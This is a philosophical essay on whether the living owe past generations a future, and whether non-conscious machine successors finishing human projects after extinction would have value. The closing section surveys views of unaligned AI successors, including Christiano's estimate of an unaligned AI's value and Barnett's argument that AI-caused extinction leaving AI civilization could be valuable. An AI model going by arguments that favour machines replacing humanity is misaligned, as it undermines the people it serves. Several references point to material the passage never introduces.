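The living may owe a dead person something even if nothing that happens after her death can be good or bad for her. Partridge thought the living owe it to one another to keep their promises to the dead. But most of the people who helped build the last generation's world never asked for a promise, and some gave up a great deal for people they would never meet. The philosophers Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue that causing human extinction would wrong these past people.

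### Wasted sacrifices

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Kaczmarek and Beard imagine that humanity unanimously decides to end itself. On some plausible moral views, this would not be wrong, because an act can't be wrong unless it wrongs somebody (the No Complainants Claim). Everyone alive has agreed, and the people who might have come later will never exist to complain. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that people in the past would have a complaint.

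Their main example is a transplant. Jeff needs a new liver through no fault of his own, and a stranger called Michael gives him part of his, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Michael had no duty to help, and Jeff may have promised him nothing. Still, Jeff seems to have treated Michael badly. Kaczmarek and Beard conclude that some sacrifices give the people who benefit from them a reason to make good use of them. They call the general principle the *Unfinished Business Account*, and Kaczmarek and Beard restate it in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, a reply to a critic. With that principle as its first step, their argument runs roughly as follows:

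1. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice that goes beyond her duty, and reasonably judges that it will enable others to achieve a greater good. If those others fail to promote that good, they wrong her.
2. Many people in the past made sacrifices of this kind for later generations.
3. Part of the good they made possible consists of the good lives that people could lead in the future.
4. Causing human extinction would prevent those lives.
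5. So causing human extinction would wrong the people who made the sacrifices.

Step 2 covers fewer people than it might seem to. A conscript who died in a trench didn't choose his sacrifice, and a mother who went hungry for her children may have thought no further ahead than her grandchildren. But the argument requires only that some people gave up a lot for posterity, and surely some did.

Portmore thinks it is good for a person if her sacrifices turn out not to have been wasted, but Kaczmarek and Beard don't claim that wasting a sacrifice makes the dead person's life go worse. If they are right, we might owe it to an astronomer to finish her catalogue even though finishing it would do her no good. The Strong Pareto axiom compares only how well people's lives go, so a debt of this kind could not make it apply.

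### The college fund and the kitchen

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns criticised the argument in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). One of her two objections is that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. A doctor might die testing a vaccine that goes on to save a million lives. If that is enough to make the doctor's sacrifice worthwhile, extinction doesn't waste it. But if the sacrifice is worthwhile only once all its possible benefits are realised, it can never become worthwhile, because humanity will end some day and the vaccine could always have saved one more person.

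Finneron-Burns also doubted that there is any wrong here. Kaczmarek and Beard had said that a person who makes a sacrifice for others trusts them to get as much value from it as they can. She replied that trust requires an agreement, and we never made one with our ancestors. If I give my neighbours a million dollars, hoping that they will set up a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they have not betrayed my trust.

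Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours do betray my trust, but with an adequate excuse. Giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own, perhaps too large for me to ask of them. The trust Kaczmarek and Beard have in mind doesn't require an agreement. I expected my neighbours to do what they ought to do with the money. If they do wrong, they do so by disregarding the reasons my sacrifice gave them, not by disregarding my wishes.

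This is more convincing about Jeff than about the neighbours. A liver can only keep someone alive, so it is obvious how to make good use of it. But people can spend money on anything, and someone who wants it spent on college can say so.

Their answer to the problem of the vaccine is better. They say that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and that making it more worthwhile is always better, however worthwhile it already is. We therefore don't need to identify which life saved finally justified the doctor's death. Whether we have an obligation to help depends on how worthwhile her sacrifice would be with and without our help, what we would have to give up to help, and how well the obligation fits with the burdens we are inclined to take on anyway. Nobody can oblige us to give up more than the original benefactor did.

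These limits make the principle easier to accept but weaken the conclusion about extinction. In the original case everybody wants humanity to end. Raising children is a heavy burden for people who don't want them, and Kaczmarek and Beard say that obligations to the past can be decisive only if they broadly fit our long-term interests and our idea of a good life. So the unanimous decision could wrong the dead in one respect and still be permissible. That refutes the claim that the decision wrongs no one, but it is far from showing that the decision would be "heinous", as their original abstract puts it.

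The exchange also led them to doubt the wording of their principle. If Michael had given up ten years so that Jeff could gain at most eight, the principle as stated wouldn't apply, because eight years are not a greater good than ten. Yet Jeff would still seem to wrong Michael by drinking those years away. They suggest that "some good" could replace "a greater good", but warn that this might bring other complications.

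### Is existence a benefit?

Finneron-Burns's other objection concerns who would benefit from humanity's survival. Jeff benefited from the liver, and she considers two possible beneficiaries of survival, humanity itself and the people who would live in the future.

She argued that if humanity is the beneficiary, the benefit can only be a longer existence. Kaczmarek and Beard reply with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which every generation dies and vanishes without a trace before the next one is born. The species lasts just as long, but it has no history, traditions or relationships between parents and children, so it lacks much of what seems valuable about humanity.

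Kaczmarek and Beard prefer the other candidate. Finneron-Burns objected that this assumes we can benefit people by causing them to exist, which many of their opponents deny. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that existence can be good for a person without being *better* for her than never existing. Her life only has to be good, whereas a comparison would require people who never exist to have some level of well-being. They add that most people think it is bad for someone to be created for a life of misery, and that it would be odd to accept such harms but reject the matching benefits.

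Their best example is gratitude toward Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who disobeyed military orders during the Cold War and so helped to prevent nuclear war. Many people now alive would never have been born if that war had happened, so Petrov and Arkhipov didn't make them better off than they would otherwise have been. Many of them are grateful anyway, and their gratitude doesn't seem misplaced.

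Even if existence is a benefit, it doesn't follow that we should create people for their own sake. Beard and Kaczmarek had come close to that view in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020), arguing that nothing in the moral theories of Finneron-Burns and Frick rules out a possible person having a claim to be brought into existence. The argument from sacrifice doesn't depend on such claims, because on that argument we should secure good future lives for the sake of the past people whose sacrifices made them possible.

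We may instead be grateful to Petrov because preventing nuclear war was simply good, whether or not he did it for us. Kaczmarek and Beard mention this explanation but don't find it appealing. If it is correct, a sacrifice can achieve something worthwhile without benefiting anybody in particular, which would help the case for a machine successor.

### What machines could do with a sacrifice

The three futures differ only after the last human has died, so if the last generation wronged its ancestors by having no children, it wronged them in all three. The argument from sacrifice can therefore help rank the futures only if some of the ancestors' sacrifices become more worthwhile after extinction.

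The successor cannot further the doctor's sacrifice, because the people her vaccine saved lived their lives before the end and the machines have nobody left to vaccinate. The same is true of any sacrifice made so that later people could live well. The third step of Kaczmarek and Beard's argument requires people with lives worth living, and a civilization that feels nothing contains none. Their argument gives humanity a reason to survive, but for most sacrifices it gives no reason to prefer a faithful successor to extinction without one.

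The star catalogue may be an exception. Kaczmarek and Beard sometimes write of great goods that future people could achieve, as well as the good lives they could lead. Suppose an astronomer gave up having a family to measure stars, reasonably expecting that others would use her measurements to finish the catalogue. The last generation inherits them and can't finish in time, but could easily start a machine that would. Read literally, the Unfinished Business Account implies that the last generation would wrong her by not starting it. This holds only if a finished catalogue is good even when nobody will consult it. If the good she made possible was that people would know the stars, the machine can't promote it. If the last generation tried to start the machine and the switch failed, her sacrifice would have achieved less than it might have, but nobody would have wronged her.

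A successor that carried out people's wishes might also be unsuited to this purpose. Kaczmarek and Beard say that people who make sacrifices expect others to respond to moral reasons, "and not to my wishes, dreams and hopes." For example, a woman might go hungry for years to pay for a hospital and want her name over the door. Her sacrifice would give later people a reason to treat patients there. After extinction, the successor could maintain her name but would have no patients to treat, so it would honour the part of her plan that matters least to this argument.

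### Bennett's unfinished story

Another argument appeals to humanity's unfinished projects. In *On maximizing happiness*, Bennett (1978) argued that it is wrong to create a miserable person because an actual person will then be miserable. He did not think that the happiness of merely possible people gives us any reason to create them, so he couldn't object to extinction on the ground that it would prevent happy lives. He still felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", partly because some of humanity's long-term endeavours were not yet complete. He alluded to a possible duty to finish important business, but treated his attitude as a personal preference that he couldn't derive from a principle.

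A mere preference would not be enough, because it would be one more wish about the world, like the baker's longing for a catalogue he never worked on. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to find in Bennett's remarks a reason that other people should share. Despite the title, he doesn't rely on Kaczmarek and Beard, because he is sceptical of appeals to past sacrifices in this context.

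Knutzen contrasts his view with Scheffler's, on which we want the things we value to last. Scheffler's view, he says, gives us no reason to mind if culture stands still forever. Knutzen thinks it also matters that some endeavours advance further. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one kind of stone tool to the next, while science as we know it is only a few centuries old, so it would be strange if humanity had already exhausted its possibilities. He adds that progress isn't guaranteed and that the future could be terrible.

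Knutzen also thinks that only some goals give us a reason to keep humanity going. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe might be one. If there are going to be people, they should have enough to eat and live under fair institutions, but he denies that this is a reason for there to be people. This restriction makes the successor's task easier. Machines could never finish ending hunger and injustice among human beings after extinction, but nobody would be left hungry or oppressed, so the successor's remaining work would be mostly inquiry.

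### Projects that can be finished

Knutzen describes science as a project whose goal is the systematic comprehension of nature. People can get closer to this goal even if limits in nature or in their own minds keep them from reaching it. Art doesn't seem to have a goal of this sort. We can ask whether it would be good to go on making art, but it makes little sense to ask whether it would be good to complete it. Knutzen says that science has *progress-value* and art has *perpetuation-value*. The value of progress depends on the value of the goal. Setting off up a mountain doesn't by itself give a climber a reason to reach the top. Similarly, we have no reason to complete a worthless project just because somebody began it.

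Of the last generation's projects, the star catalogue has an end point, but keeping a cathedral standing and writing or reading poetry do not. No progress-value would be lost if the machines charted the last star, checked their work and switched themselves off. This avoids the problem with Marta's yearly readings, whose benefits might add up without limit.

Knutzen accepts that, on this view, unfinished business would give us no reason to regret humanity's extinction if humanity had never begun any such project or had finished them all. He doesn't find this too troubling, because extinction can be bad for several reasons and he claims to have identified only one.

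Knutzen uses a relay race to explain how earlier generations are connected to later successes. Only one runner crosses the finish line, but the whole team wins. He then imagines a race lasting several lifetimes. A runner who dies during the second lap contributes to the victory as much as anyone, although she isn't there to celebrate. In the same way, people who take part in science can see themselves as possible co-achievers of discoveries they won't live to hear about.

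This suggests that a dead astronomer could benefit from the finished catalogue by sharing in the achievement. Knutzen warns against making too much of this, saying it would be "strangely narcissistic" to look at humanity's future achievements and care most about one's own small contribution. Someone who never contributed to science can still think it important that science succeeds.

### Meaning and welfare

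Knutzen suggests that finishing science might matter because further progress would make humanity's future more *meaningful*. He offers this as an alternative to the view, which he grants is natural, that it matters only because it would make people better off. He starts from the philosopher Susan Wolf's work on individual lives. Parents want their child's life to have meaning, but not as much meaning as possible at the expense of everything else that is good for the child. So meaning can't be the whole of a person's welfare, though it may be part of it.

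Knutzen then extends the idea to history by imagining that culture has come to a standstill a million years from now. People still have friends, make art and contemplate the quantum world, and their lives are full of meaning. But humanity's future would lack another kind of meaning, because no further important developments would occur. He thinks it would obviously be meaningful for these people to discover a unified theory of the physical forces, even if scientific progress made no difference to how well off they were.

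Knutzen also asks us to compare a long future of little cultural achievement with a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first lasts a million years and the second a hundred thousand, with the same population and equally good lives. The first contains ten times as much welfare. He thinks that if we are at all tempted by the second, something other than welfare must be attracting us.

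When we imagine a million years without a discovery, we may suspect that the people living through them are bored, so it is hard to be sure that we have held welfare constant. James Fanciullo raises a different worry in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024). He argues that views which add some further value of humanity to the welfare of future lives will inevitably run into conflicts. Whether or not this applies to Knutzen, comparing the plain ending with a faithful successor doesn't involve trading away any future person's welfare, because neither contains future people.

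That makes the comparison a stricter test than any of Knutzen's own cases, all of which include people. His cases support the claim that something besides the amount of welfare in a future affects how meaningful it is. The claim that a future could be meaningful with no conscious being in it is much stronger, and someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

### The lights nobody sees

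Knutzen raises a similar objection. In Knutzen's example, people hold up lights so that a pattern spreads from person to person across the land. The pattern would look beautiful from space, but no one will ever see it from there, and taking part has no further value for the people holding the lights. Knutzen agrees that this would be pointless, and asks why cultural progress isn't equally pointless if its value is separate from welfare.

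He replies that, unlike the lights, the endeavours he has in mind aim at things of genuine value, are collective achievements, give meaning to participants' lives, and are something ordinary people can understand and care about. He admits some sympathy with the worry, but says that anyone who insists that progress without welfare is pointless is just restating the view that only welfare matters.

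The reply works less well for a catalogue that machines finish. Machines can preserve its connection with human effort, and the astronomers' work on it gave meaning to their lives. But in the last ten thousand years of the work, nobody takes part in a way that could give meaning to a life, and nobody is left to see the result or care about it. Knutzen says that the pattern of cultural production has no value apart from the beings for whom exploring and creating are valuable. The faithful successor's contribution is worth nothing if those beings must exist when the work is finished, but it could be worth something if it is enough that they once existed and started the work. Knutzen doesn't settle this, because in all his examples people are there both when the work starts and when it finishes.

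### Handing the baton to a machine

Knutzen writes that for science to continue, "some future human beings" must "carry the baton forward". It doesn't matter to him which human beings do this, or whether any particular one of them finds the work meaningful. He is writing about people and leaves open whether a machine could carry on the work.

Whether it matters that the faithful successor feels nothing could depend on whether it is a member of the team or part of the team's equipment. An archer who dies while her arrow is in the air has still hit the target when it lands, and the arrow doesn't have to be her teammate for the success to be hers. If the successor is like the arrow, its lack of feeling doesn't matter, and the success belongs to the people who built it and the people whose measurements it used. But an arrow makes no decisions, and as with Portmore's calculator, the comparison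 weakens the longer the machines work unsupervised.

If the machines must instead belong to the team, we need to know what membership requires. Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that philosophers who write about extinction don't agree on what "humanity" means, and that our definition depends on what we value about humans. Someone who mainly values problem-solving ability might count a sufficiently capable machine as a member, but someone who values curiosity, or delight in finding things out, would have to exclude a machine without feelings, however well it worked.

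Knutzen discusses feelings only briefly. In Wolf's account, a person's life has meaning only if she cares about what she is doing. Knutzen thinks something similar may hold for collective projects, but that it would suffice for enough participants to find the project meaningful, since even a committed person has spells of boredom and doubt. How this applies to the successor depends on whether we count people or years. Nearly every astronomer who worked on the catalogue may have cared about it, but the machines might work for twenty times as long as the humans did, which would be hard to treat as a mere spell of boredom.

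### A final theory with no reader

A star catalogue is complete when it lists every star correctly, so the machines can finish it even if they understand nothing. But Knutzen says the goal of science as a whole is comprehension, and it isn't clear that there can be comprehension where nobody is conscious.

Suppose the machines work out a correct theory of all the physical forces, derive everything that follows from it, and store the result. Whether anyone has then comprehended nature depends on what understanding is. On one view, the machines have, because they can answer any question about the theory, apply it to new cases and explain why rival theories fail. We would usually take these abilities as proof that a student had understood. On another view, understanding includes an experience of grasping how things fit together, which the machines lack. Science would then have stopped just short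 of its goal, even though the stored theory contained all the answers.

If clarity requires consciousness, no part of the machines' science is clear to anyone, and combining the parts doesn't change that. A defender of the machines might object that no human being understands the whole of science either. Knutzen himself says that individual people have rather dim capacities for comprehending nature, and thinks that we make progress only collectively. But when many people share the understanding of a theory, each part of it is clear to at least one of them.

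Someone who takes the stricter view can still give the machines some credit, because they would have removed every obstacle to understanding the theory except the lack of a person to understand it. That might be worth a lot if conscious beings later evolved or arrived from elsewhere and read the theory, but it is hard to see what it would be worth otherwise.

### Does meaning need someone to care?

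Knutzen borrows the idea of meaning from Wolf, who holds that people find meaning when they actively engage in objectively valuable projects that they sufficiently care about. Recognising a project's value without taking part isn't enough. In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny argues that if history as a whole can have this kind of meaning, which he doesn't try to establish, and if it works as it does in an individual life, our reasons to prevent extinction differ from those Knutzen gives in three ways.

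Wolf's examples of meaningful activity include adding to knowledge, making art, and improving the lives of people and animals. The last two have no natural end. Barcelona's Sagrada Família will one day be finished, more than 140 years after work on it began, but people can go on making art after that. Even abolishing slavery doesn't complete the work of improving lives, because upholding the laws against it takes continued effort. So humanity would still have a reason to survive if it completed science.

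The reasons also don't depend on humanity having already started something. If humanity had drifted along without science, art or any attempt to improve the world, Masny thinks it would have a reason to find something worthwhile to do, just as a person who lived like this would. It could then also have a reason to avoid extinction, so that it had time to begin.

Masny's third point concerns Knutzen's claim that his own view makes history matter in a way that adding up welfare doesn't, since total welfare would be the same if all the happy people lived at once. Masny compares a future in which billions of people complete science in fifty years with one in which equally many people, just as engaged, take five thousand. He finds the two equally meaningful. In practice, a longer future would probably contain more meaning, but it would probably also contain more welfare.

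Masny thinks these points widen the case for human survival, but they mostly weaken the case for a faithful successor. A machine that feels nothing may carry out a project, but it doesn't care about the project in the way Wolf's account seems to require, so its ten thousand years of work would add no meaning of this kind. The astronomers were engaged in their project, but they were just as engaged in the plain ending, and Wolf's conditions, as Masny states them, don't require a project to succeed. If meaning comes from engaging in worthwhile work rather than from completing it, the astronomers already had all of that meaning when they died.

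This is a reason to hesitate before using Wolf's account in this way. Portmore's Dr Smith engaged fully in a valuable project, and it still seems to matter that her cure was lost. A view of meaning that left out this loss would also leave out what worried Bennett when he said the story shouldn't stop. Masny allows that Knutzen may be right about which reasons there are, but says that meaning in history must then work quite differently from meaning in a life, and that somebody needs to explain why. Such an explanation might show that completion has a value of its own. Until we have one, we can't tell whether completion by machines would have that value too.

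### Reasoning as the thing worth saving

Some philosophers instead locate the value in rational activity. Clifton's *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* examines the view that postponing extinction matters if it ensures that such activity continues. At first sight, this view suits a machine successor much better than Knutzen's does, because the machines could go on reasoning indefinitely without needing any project to be handed down.

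Clifton came to the view because he was dissatisfied with the utilitarian one. He points out that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia if enough people lived in it, yet losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not. He finds, regretfully, that the appeal to rational activity meets similar objections to those against utilitarianism, and that they are even harder to answer. Critics of utilitarianism deny that we have reason to create happy people, and Clifton makes the parallel point that we have reason to make existing people rational but not to create new people who are rational. It would presumably be even harder to find a reason to make rational machines just to increase the amount of reasoning in the world.

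It is also unclear whether machines that feel nothing could reason in the relevant sense. Qureshi and Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, report his suspicion that genuine autonomy might require consciousness. A rational agent's beliefs probably need some justification, and conscious experience may provide it. When an astronomer believes that a star has dimmed, what she saw through the telescope seems to justify her belief. A machine's sensor also registers the change and alters what the machine does next, but a thermostat responds to temperature in the same way, and nobody thinks that it has justified beliefs. Mogensen says it isn't clear that justification depends on conscious experience. Much of mathematics, for instance, seems to rest on proof rather than on anything we see.

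If rational activity requires consciousness, it ends with the last human in all three futures, so its value gives no reason to prefer any of them. If it doesn't, both the faithful and the indifferent successor engage in it, and the indifferent one might reason just as well about its own goals as the faithful one does about ours.

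## Non-conscious successors in the debate over AI, 2014 to 2026

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined machines building a civilization far richer than ours, with structures more intricate than anything on earth today. Nobody in it is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally. He called it a Disneyland without children, and thought competition might produce it without anyone choosing it.

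Bostrom objected that nobody would be there to benefit from a society without conscious beings. In his work on desires he had weighed the wishes of the dead by how long they held them, but here he didn't ask whether the people who built such a society had wanted it. If they had, and if the dead can benefit, somebody does benefit. However, people who build a Disneyland normally want children to enjoy it, and a park without children doesn't satisfy that wish.

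Four years later Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI to try to do what people want), asked which AIs would be good successors if alignment failed. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. His rough guess was that an unaligned AI flourishing in its own way might recover a quarter of the value lost if alignment failed. He added that further thought could lower this figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

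Christiano separated two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI deserves moral consideration, and whether the things it wants are worth wanting. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* illustrates the difference with animals. Many people think animals deserve moral consideration, but few would want them to run the world. For the long-run future, Christiano cared mostly about what the AI wants. By that standard, a faithful successor could do well even though it feels nothing, while one indifferent to human wishes might resemble the "automated PepsiCo" he imagined spreading through the universe.

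The wishes of the dead play no part in his argument. He favoured aligned AI mainly because it would let people keep thinking about what they want before doing anything irreversible. A faithful successor has lost that advantage, because the people whose wishes it carries out can't reconsider them. He based his case for some unaligned successors on the golden rule, arguing that we should perhaps treat an alien civilization as we would want it to treat us, whatever our ancestors hoped for.

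### Robots that hand down human value

The closest published discussion of a faithful successor began with a proposal to build robots to succeed humanity. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) suppose that climate change or incurable viruses are slowly making the earth uninhabitable for people, and argue that we should then build successors to preserve what is valuable about us. They start from the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that if sentient life exists only on earth, it may be the only thing of intrinsic value in the universe. Its end would then be a loss on a cosmic scale, and we should try to save at least part of what we would otherwise lose.

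Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother whose daughter may die asks a robot, Klara, to learn the girl's manner and attitudes so that it can take her place. They imagine robots that would each copy a particular person, absorbing that person's memories as stories, images and sounds, and taking on the person's tastes, affections and purposes in life. There could be too few robots to copy everyone, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that people could agree on this, and would give the choice to a machine-learning algorithm, perhaps after a democratic vote to do so.

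Lavazza and Vilaça expect that such robots would probably not be conscious, and they accept that Kahane would probably call their value merely instrumental. But they argue that successors would preserve some of the value in the human world, all of which would be lost if humanity went extinct without them. One reason is that the robots could behave morally without having moral motives, as Klara does when she gives up one of her own components for the girl's sake. Another is that they could try to restart life from chemicals, or speed up evolution until it produced beings like us. Lavazza and Vilaça conclude that robots without feelings would have an "intermediate" kind of value.

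Neither reason is strong when the robots are the only ones left. Klara makes her sacrifice for a girl who can suffer and recover, but robots that feel nothing have no one to spare from suffering unless sentient animals have survived. The second reason is better, because a world that has conscious beings again could be very good, but the value would lie in those beings, and the robots would matter only as a means of producing them. That reason also falls outside the comparison between the three futures, in which the machines never create anyone who can feel.

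The wishes of the dead are a minor part of the proposal. Lavazza and Vilaça expect that many people would want a robot successor as a way to go on living in another form. They don't argue that we should build the robots because people want them, or that the robots should do what people wanted. Still, a robot that copied an astronomer's purposes would presumably try to finish her star catalogue, because it had inherited her aim rather than because she had left instructions.

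Inheriting an aim is a less reliable way to carry out a person's wishes. The algorithm might leave out the stubbornness an astronomer needs to finish a catalogue. It might also not copy her at all if it calculates that a society of robots needs few astronomers. The robots could also change their aims later. In their reply to a critic, Lavazza and Vilaça say that successors should have some freedom of behaviour to cope with a changing environment, and that nobody can predict what they would become.

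### Could we survive as zombies?

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, asks how valuable the world would be if the proposal worked. He first considers the possibility that the astronomer could outlive humanity as a machine without feelings, and that this could be good for her. On one popular theory of personal identity, a person survives if there are enough connections between her memories, beliefs, desires and other mental states at different times. If we can define those states by what they do, without reference to how they feel, then a robot that shares the astronomer's memories and desires might *be* the astronomer. Some goods, such as getting what she wants or acquiring knowledge, may not depend on experience either.

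This would avoid most of the debate about posthumous benefit. If the robot is the astronomer, she isn't dead, so the catalogue is finished during her life and there is a subject who can benefit. But the argument needs several disputed assumptions, and Erler doesn't find them fully persuasive. If it succeeded, the machine would also have a well-being of its own, which the faithful successor by definition lacks.

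Erler then argues that even if these goods were available to a machine, they might be worth little without any experience. He asks how many of us would choose to live much longer if we had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, completely unaware of what we were doing. We might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge, play the piano brilliantly, or even finish a novel we would otherwise have left incomplete, though no one, including us, would ever consciously read it. He thinks few of us would want this.

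The example is persuasive about the extra years, but less so about the novel. Someone can think sleepwalking is a worthless way to live and still prefer that her book be finished. Erler also chose a kind of work that is normally written for readers. It is less obvious whether a mathematician who has spent thirty years looking for a proof would rather have her sleepwalking body complete it or die with it incomplete. She may say it makes no difference to her, but it wouldn't be odd for her to want the proof.

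Erler's other example is a world full of machines like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. The machines keep advancing science and culture, but no conscious observer ever notices. Erler doubts that this would have much value. He seems right, but those machines aren't carrying on anything that a person cared about. They resemble the indifferent successor, so someone could agree with Erler about them and still think that finishing the astronomers' catalogue is worth something because the astronomers wanted it.

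Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, replied that their robots would do more than follow orders. They describe a "perfect zombie", an AI that carries out instructions blindly, without consciousness or freedom. They think this would be the best sort of AI for rescuing humanity from a threat, because it would do exactly what we designed it to do. But they say it would not preserve the value human beings have. They want successors to keep the human heritage and create new forms of life that can become conscious.

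A faithful successor is very close to the perfect zombie described by the best-known defenders of robot heirs. They would give it little credit for doing what people wanted, which is what distinguishes it from the indifferent successor, because they value obedience in a tool but not in an heir. This is consistent with their argument, which was about preserving value and not about benefiting the dead. Anyone who wants to defend the faithful successor for the sake of the dead therefore has to look elsewhere for support.

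### A witness that experiences nothing

In the same exchange, Walter Glannon, who had earlier denied that events after death can harm anyone, asked whether creating successors could produce any value. Lavazza and Vilaça answered that if intrinsic value requires sentience, successors without it could still have instrumental value as "active witnesses to the acts of value performed by human beings." This suggestion bears directly on what machines could do for the dead, but Lavazza and Vilaça didn't explain what they meant by a witness.

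A witness, in the ordinary sense, is someone who saw an event happen. The successors would have been present for very little of human history. A robot built shortly before the end would have only records of Stanislav Petrov's refusal to report an attack, as a historian does. It might have its own footage of the last astronomers at work. But we wouldn't normally say that a shop's security camera witnessed a theft, even though its footage may be better evidence than a customer's memory.

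Sometimes we need a witness only to establish the facts later. Two people watch a man sign his will because a court may one day ask them whether he signed it, and what they feel at the time is irrelevant. A machine could do this job without feeling anything, and more actively than an archive, by repairing damaged records, translating them and answering questions about them. But someone would have to consult it. Lavazza and Vilaça mention that human knowledge could be a gift to extraterrestrials who reach the earth after we have gone. If there is a fair chance of such visitors, keeping the records is worth something for their sake, but the machine is no use as a witness if nobody ever comes.

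Bearing witness to courage or suffering takes more than keeping accurate records. A survivor who bears witness to a massacre wants her listeners to grasp how terrible it was. A machine could state correctly that Petrov was brave and that millions of people owed him their lives. Whether it could appreciate his bravery depends on whether appreciation involves feeling something. According to Scheffler's account of valuing, it normally does.

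One might also think the past needs a witness to keep it from disappearing. The philosopher Günther Anders wrote during the Cold War that extinction would be a second death for everyone who had already died, because it would then be as though they had never existed. This may describe how extinction would look to us, but it isn't literally true. If an astronomer measured a star in 1850, it will always be true that she did, whether or not a machine keeps a record of it. But a machine can preserve some trace of her work, which would matter to her if she wanted to leave one.

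The value of a witness therefore comes either from a later audience or from the wishes of the people whose history it records. An audience would not care whether the successor followed those wishes. A successor that stored all of human history for its own purposes would serve the audience equally well, and perhaps better, since many people would have wanted their crimes left out.

### Three views of extinction

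Philosophers disagree over whether extinction is bad only because of how it happens or also because of what comes afterwards. Going extinct is the process of dying out, and being extinct is the condition that follows. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct involves suffering or early death. On *further-loss views*, being extinct is also bad because of what the world has lost. *Pro-extinctionist views* hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of their proponents strongly oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

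On equivalence views, the three futures are equal in value, because the last generation dies of old age in each and whatever happens later is irrelevant. A common reason for holding such a view is that nobody can be harmed once everyone is dead. That reason fails if Pitcher is right that later events can be bad for people who once lived. Many equivalence theorists also think that a sudden, painless death harms the person who dies, so they already accept that something can be bad for a person who never experiences it. It would be natural for them to count unfulfilled wishes as harms too, and they could then prefer the faithful successor while still denying that the absence of future people is bad.

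How further-loss views rank the futures depends on what they say the world has lost.

| What extinction takes away | Would the faithful successor save it? | Would the indifferent successor save it? |
|---|---|---|
| Happy future lives | No | No |
| Descendants with much better lives than ours | No | No |
| Beings who act for moral reasons | Only if this requires no feeling | Only if this requires no feeling and it has moral aims |
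| Great works of art | Yes, though nobody enjoys them | Only if it has some use for them |
| Unfinished science | Yes, if nobody has to understand it | Only if its goals require it |
| The memory of past people | The records, but not fond memories | Perhaps the records |

The first row, the loss of future happy lives, matters most to many of these theorists. Some estimate that the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 digital people. If those people would have been happy, their absence is a far greater loss than the destruction of every museum on Earth. On this view, a faithful successor recovers almost none of the lost value. It recovers much more on Knutzen's view, which compares generations of scientists to runners in a relay race.

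How pro-extinctionists would rank the three futures depends on why they object to human life. The philosopher David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. None of the three futures contains human pain or anyone to deprive, so they are equally good by his argument. For people who want humanity gone for the sake of the environment, extinction without a machine successor would probably be best, because a machine civilization needs mines and power stations that would harm forests and rivers. Both groups would have reason to fear the robots Lavazza and Vilaça describe, which might bring back the kind of life they object to.

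### Would the successor still be humanity?

Under some definitions, humanity can survive the death of every human being. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. If intelligence doesn't require consciousness, both the faithful and the indifferent successor qualify, and humanity doesn't go extinct in either future. But Bostrom's Disneyland would also qualify, so survival in this sense can't be all he wants. Besides extinction, he counts the permanent and drastic loss of our potential as an existential catastrophe.

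Finneron-Burns uses several cases to explore what "humanity" might mean besides the human species. In one, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. People go on living and having children, but nobody can use complex language, make art or do science. She expects many readers to say that humanity is over even though the species has survived. In another case, everyone uploads their minds to machines that think, feel emotions and make discoveries. If humanity consisted only of such abilities, it would continue in the machines without human bodies.

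Finneron-Burns rejects that conclusion and defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. To explain why bodies should matter, she uses a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe which species makes the discoveries, but it can matter to us that humans make them. She concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct.

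People who disagree with her about the uploads can still agree that the faithful successor isn't humanity. Unlike the uploads, it has no good life, so it doesn't flourish, whether or not humanity also requires bodies. The philosopher Toby Ord would count any new moral agents we create as part of humanity, so on his definition the successor's status depends on whether a machine without feelings can respond to moral reasons.

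But a successor can act for us without being one of us, just as an executor can distribute a woman's estate without belonging to her family. The definition of "humanity" matters mainly for people who wanted humanity itself to continue, and then their own understanding of the word counts. An enthusiast who sincerely wanted only for intelligence from earth to spread through the galaxy would get his wish from either successor, but someone who shared Williams's feeling of kinship would not. The same applies to some astronomers, who may have wanted *people* to finish the catalogue. If Finneron-Burns is right that many of us care about our own kind in this way, a faithful successor could satisfy fewer wishes than it first appears.

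### The wishes of the people replaced

Some people in the AI debate want machines to replace us, or wouldn't mind if they did. Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that if artificial beings would live much better lives than we do, we should arrange our own extinction to free up resources for them. His argument doesn't support replacing us with machines that can't enjoy their lives. A more relevant argument is that a machine's preferences can matter morally even if it feels nothing.

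In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett says that for preference utilitarians it shouldn't matter much whether a being is conscious. He also points out that human extinction caused by AI, unlike extinction from an asteroid, would probably leave an AI civilization behind. If the AIs' preferences count as much as ours, that civilization could be as valuable as a human one. He expects many AIs to be conscious anyway.

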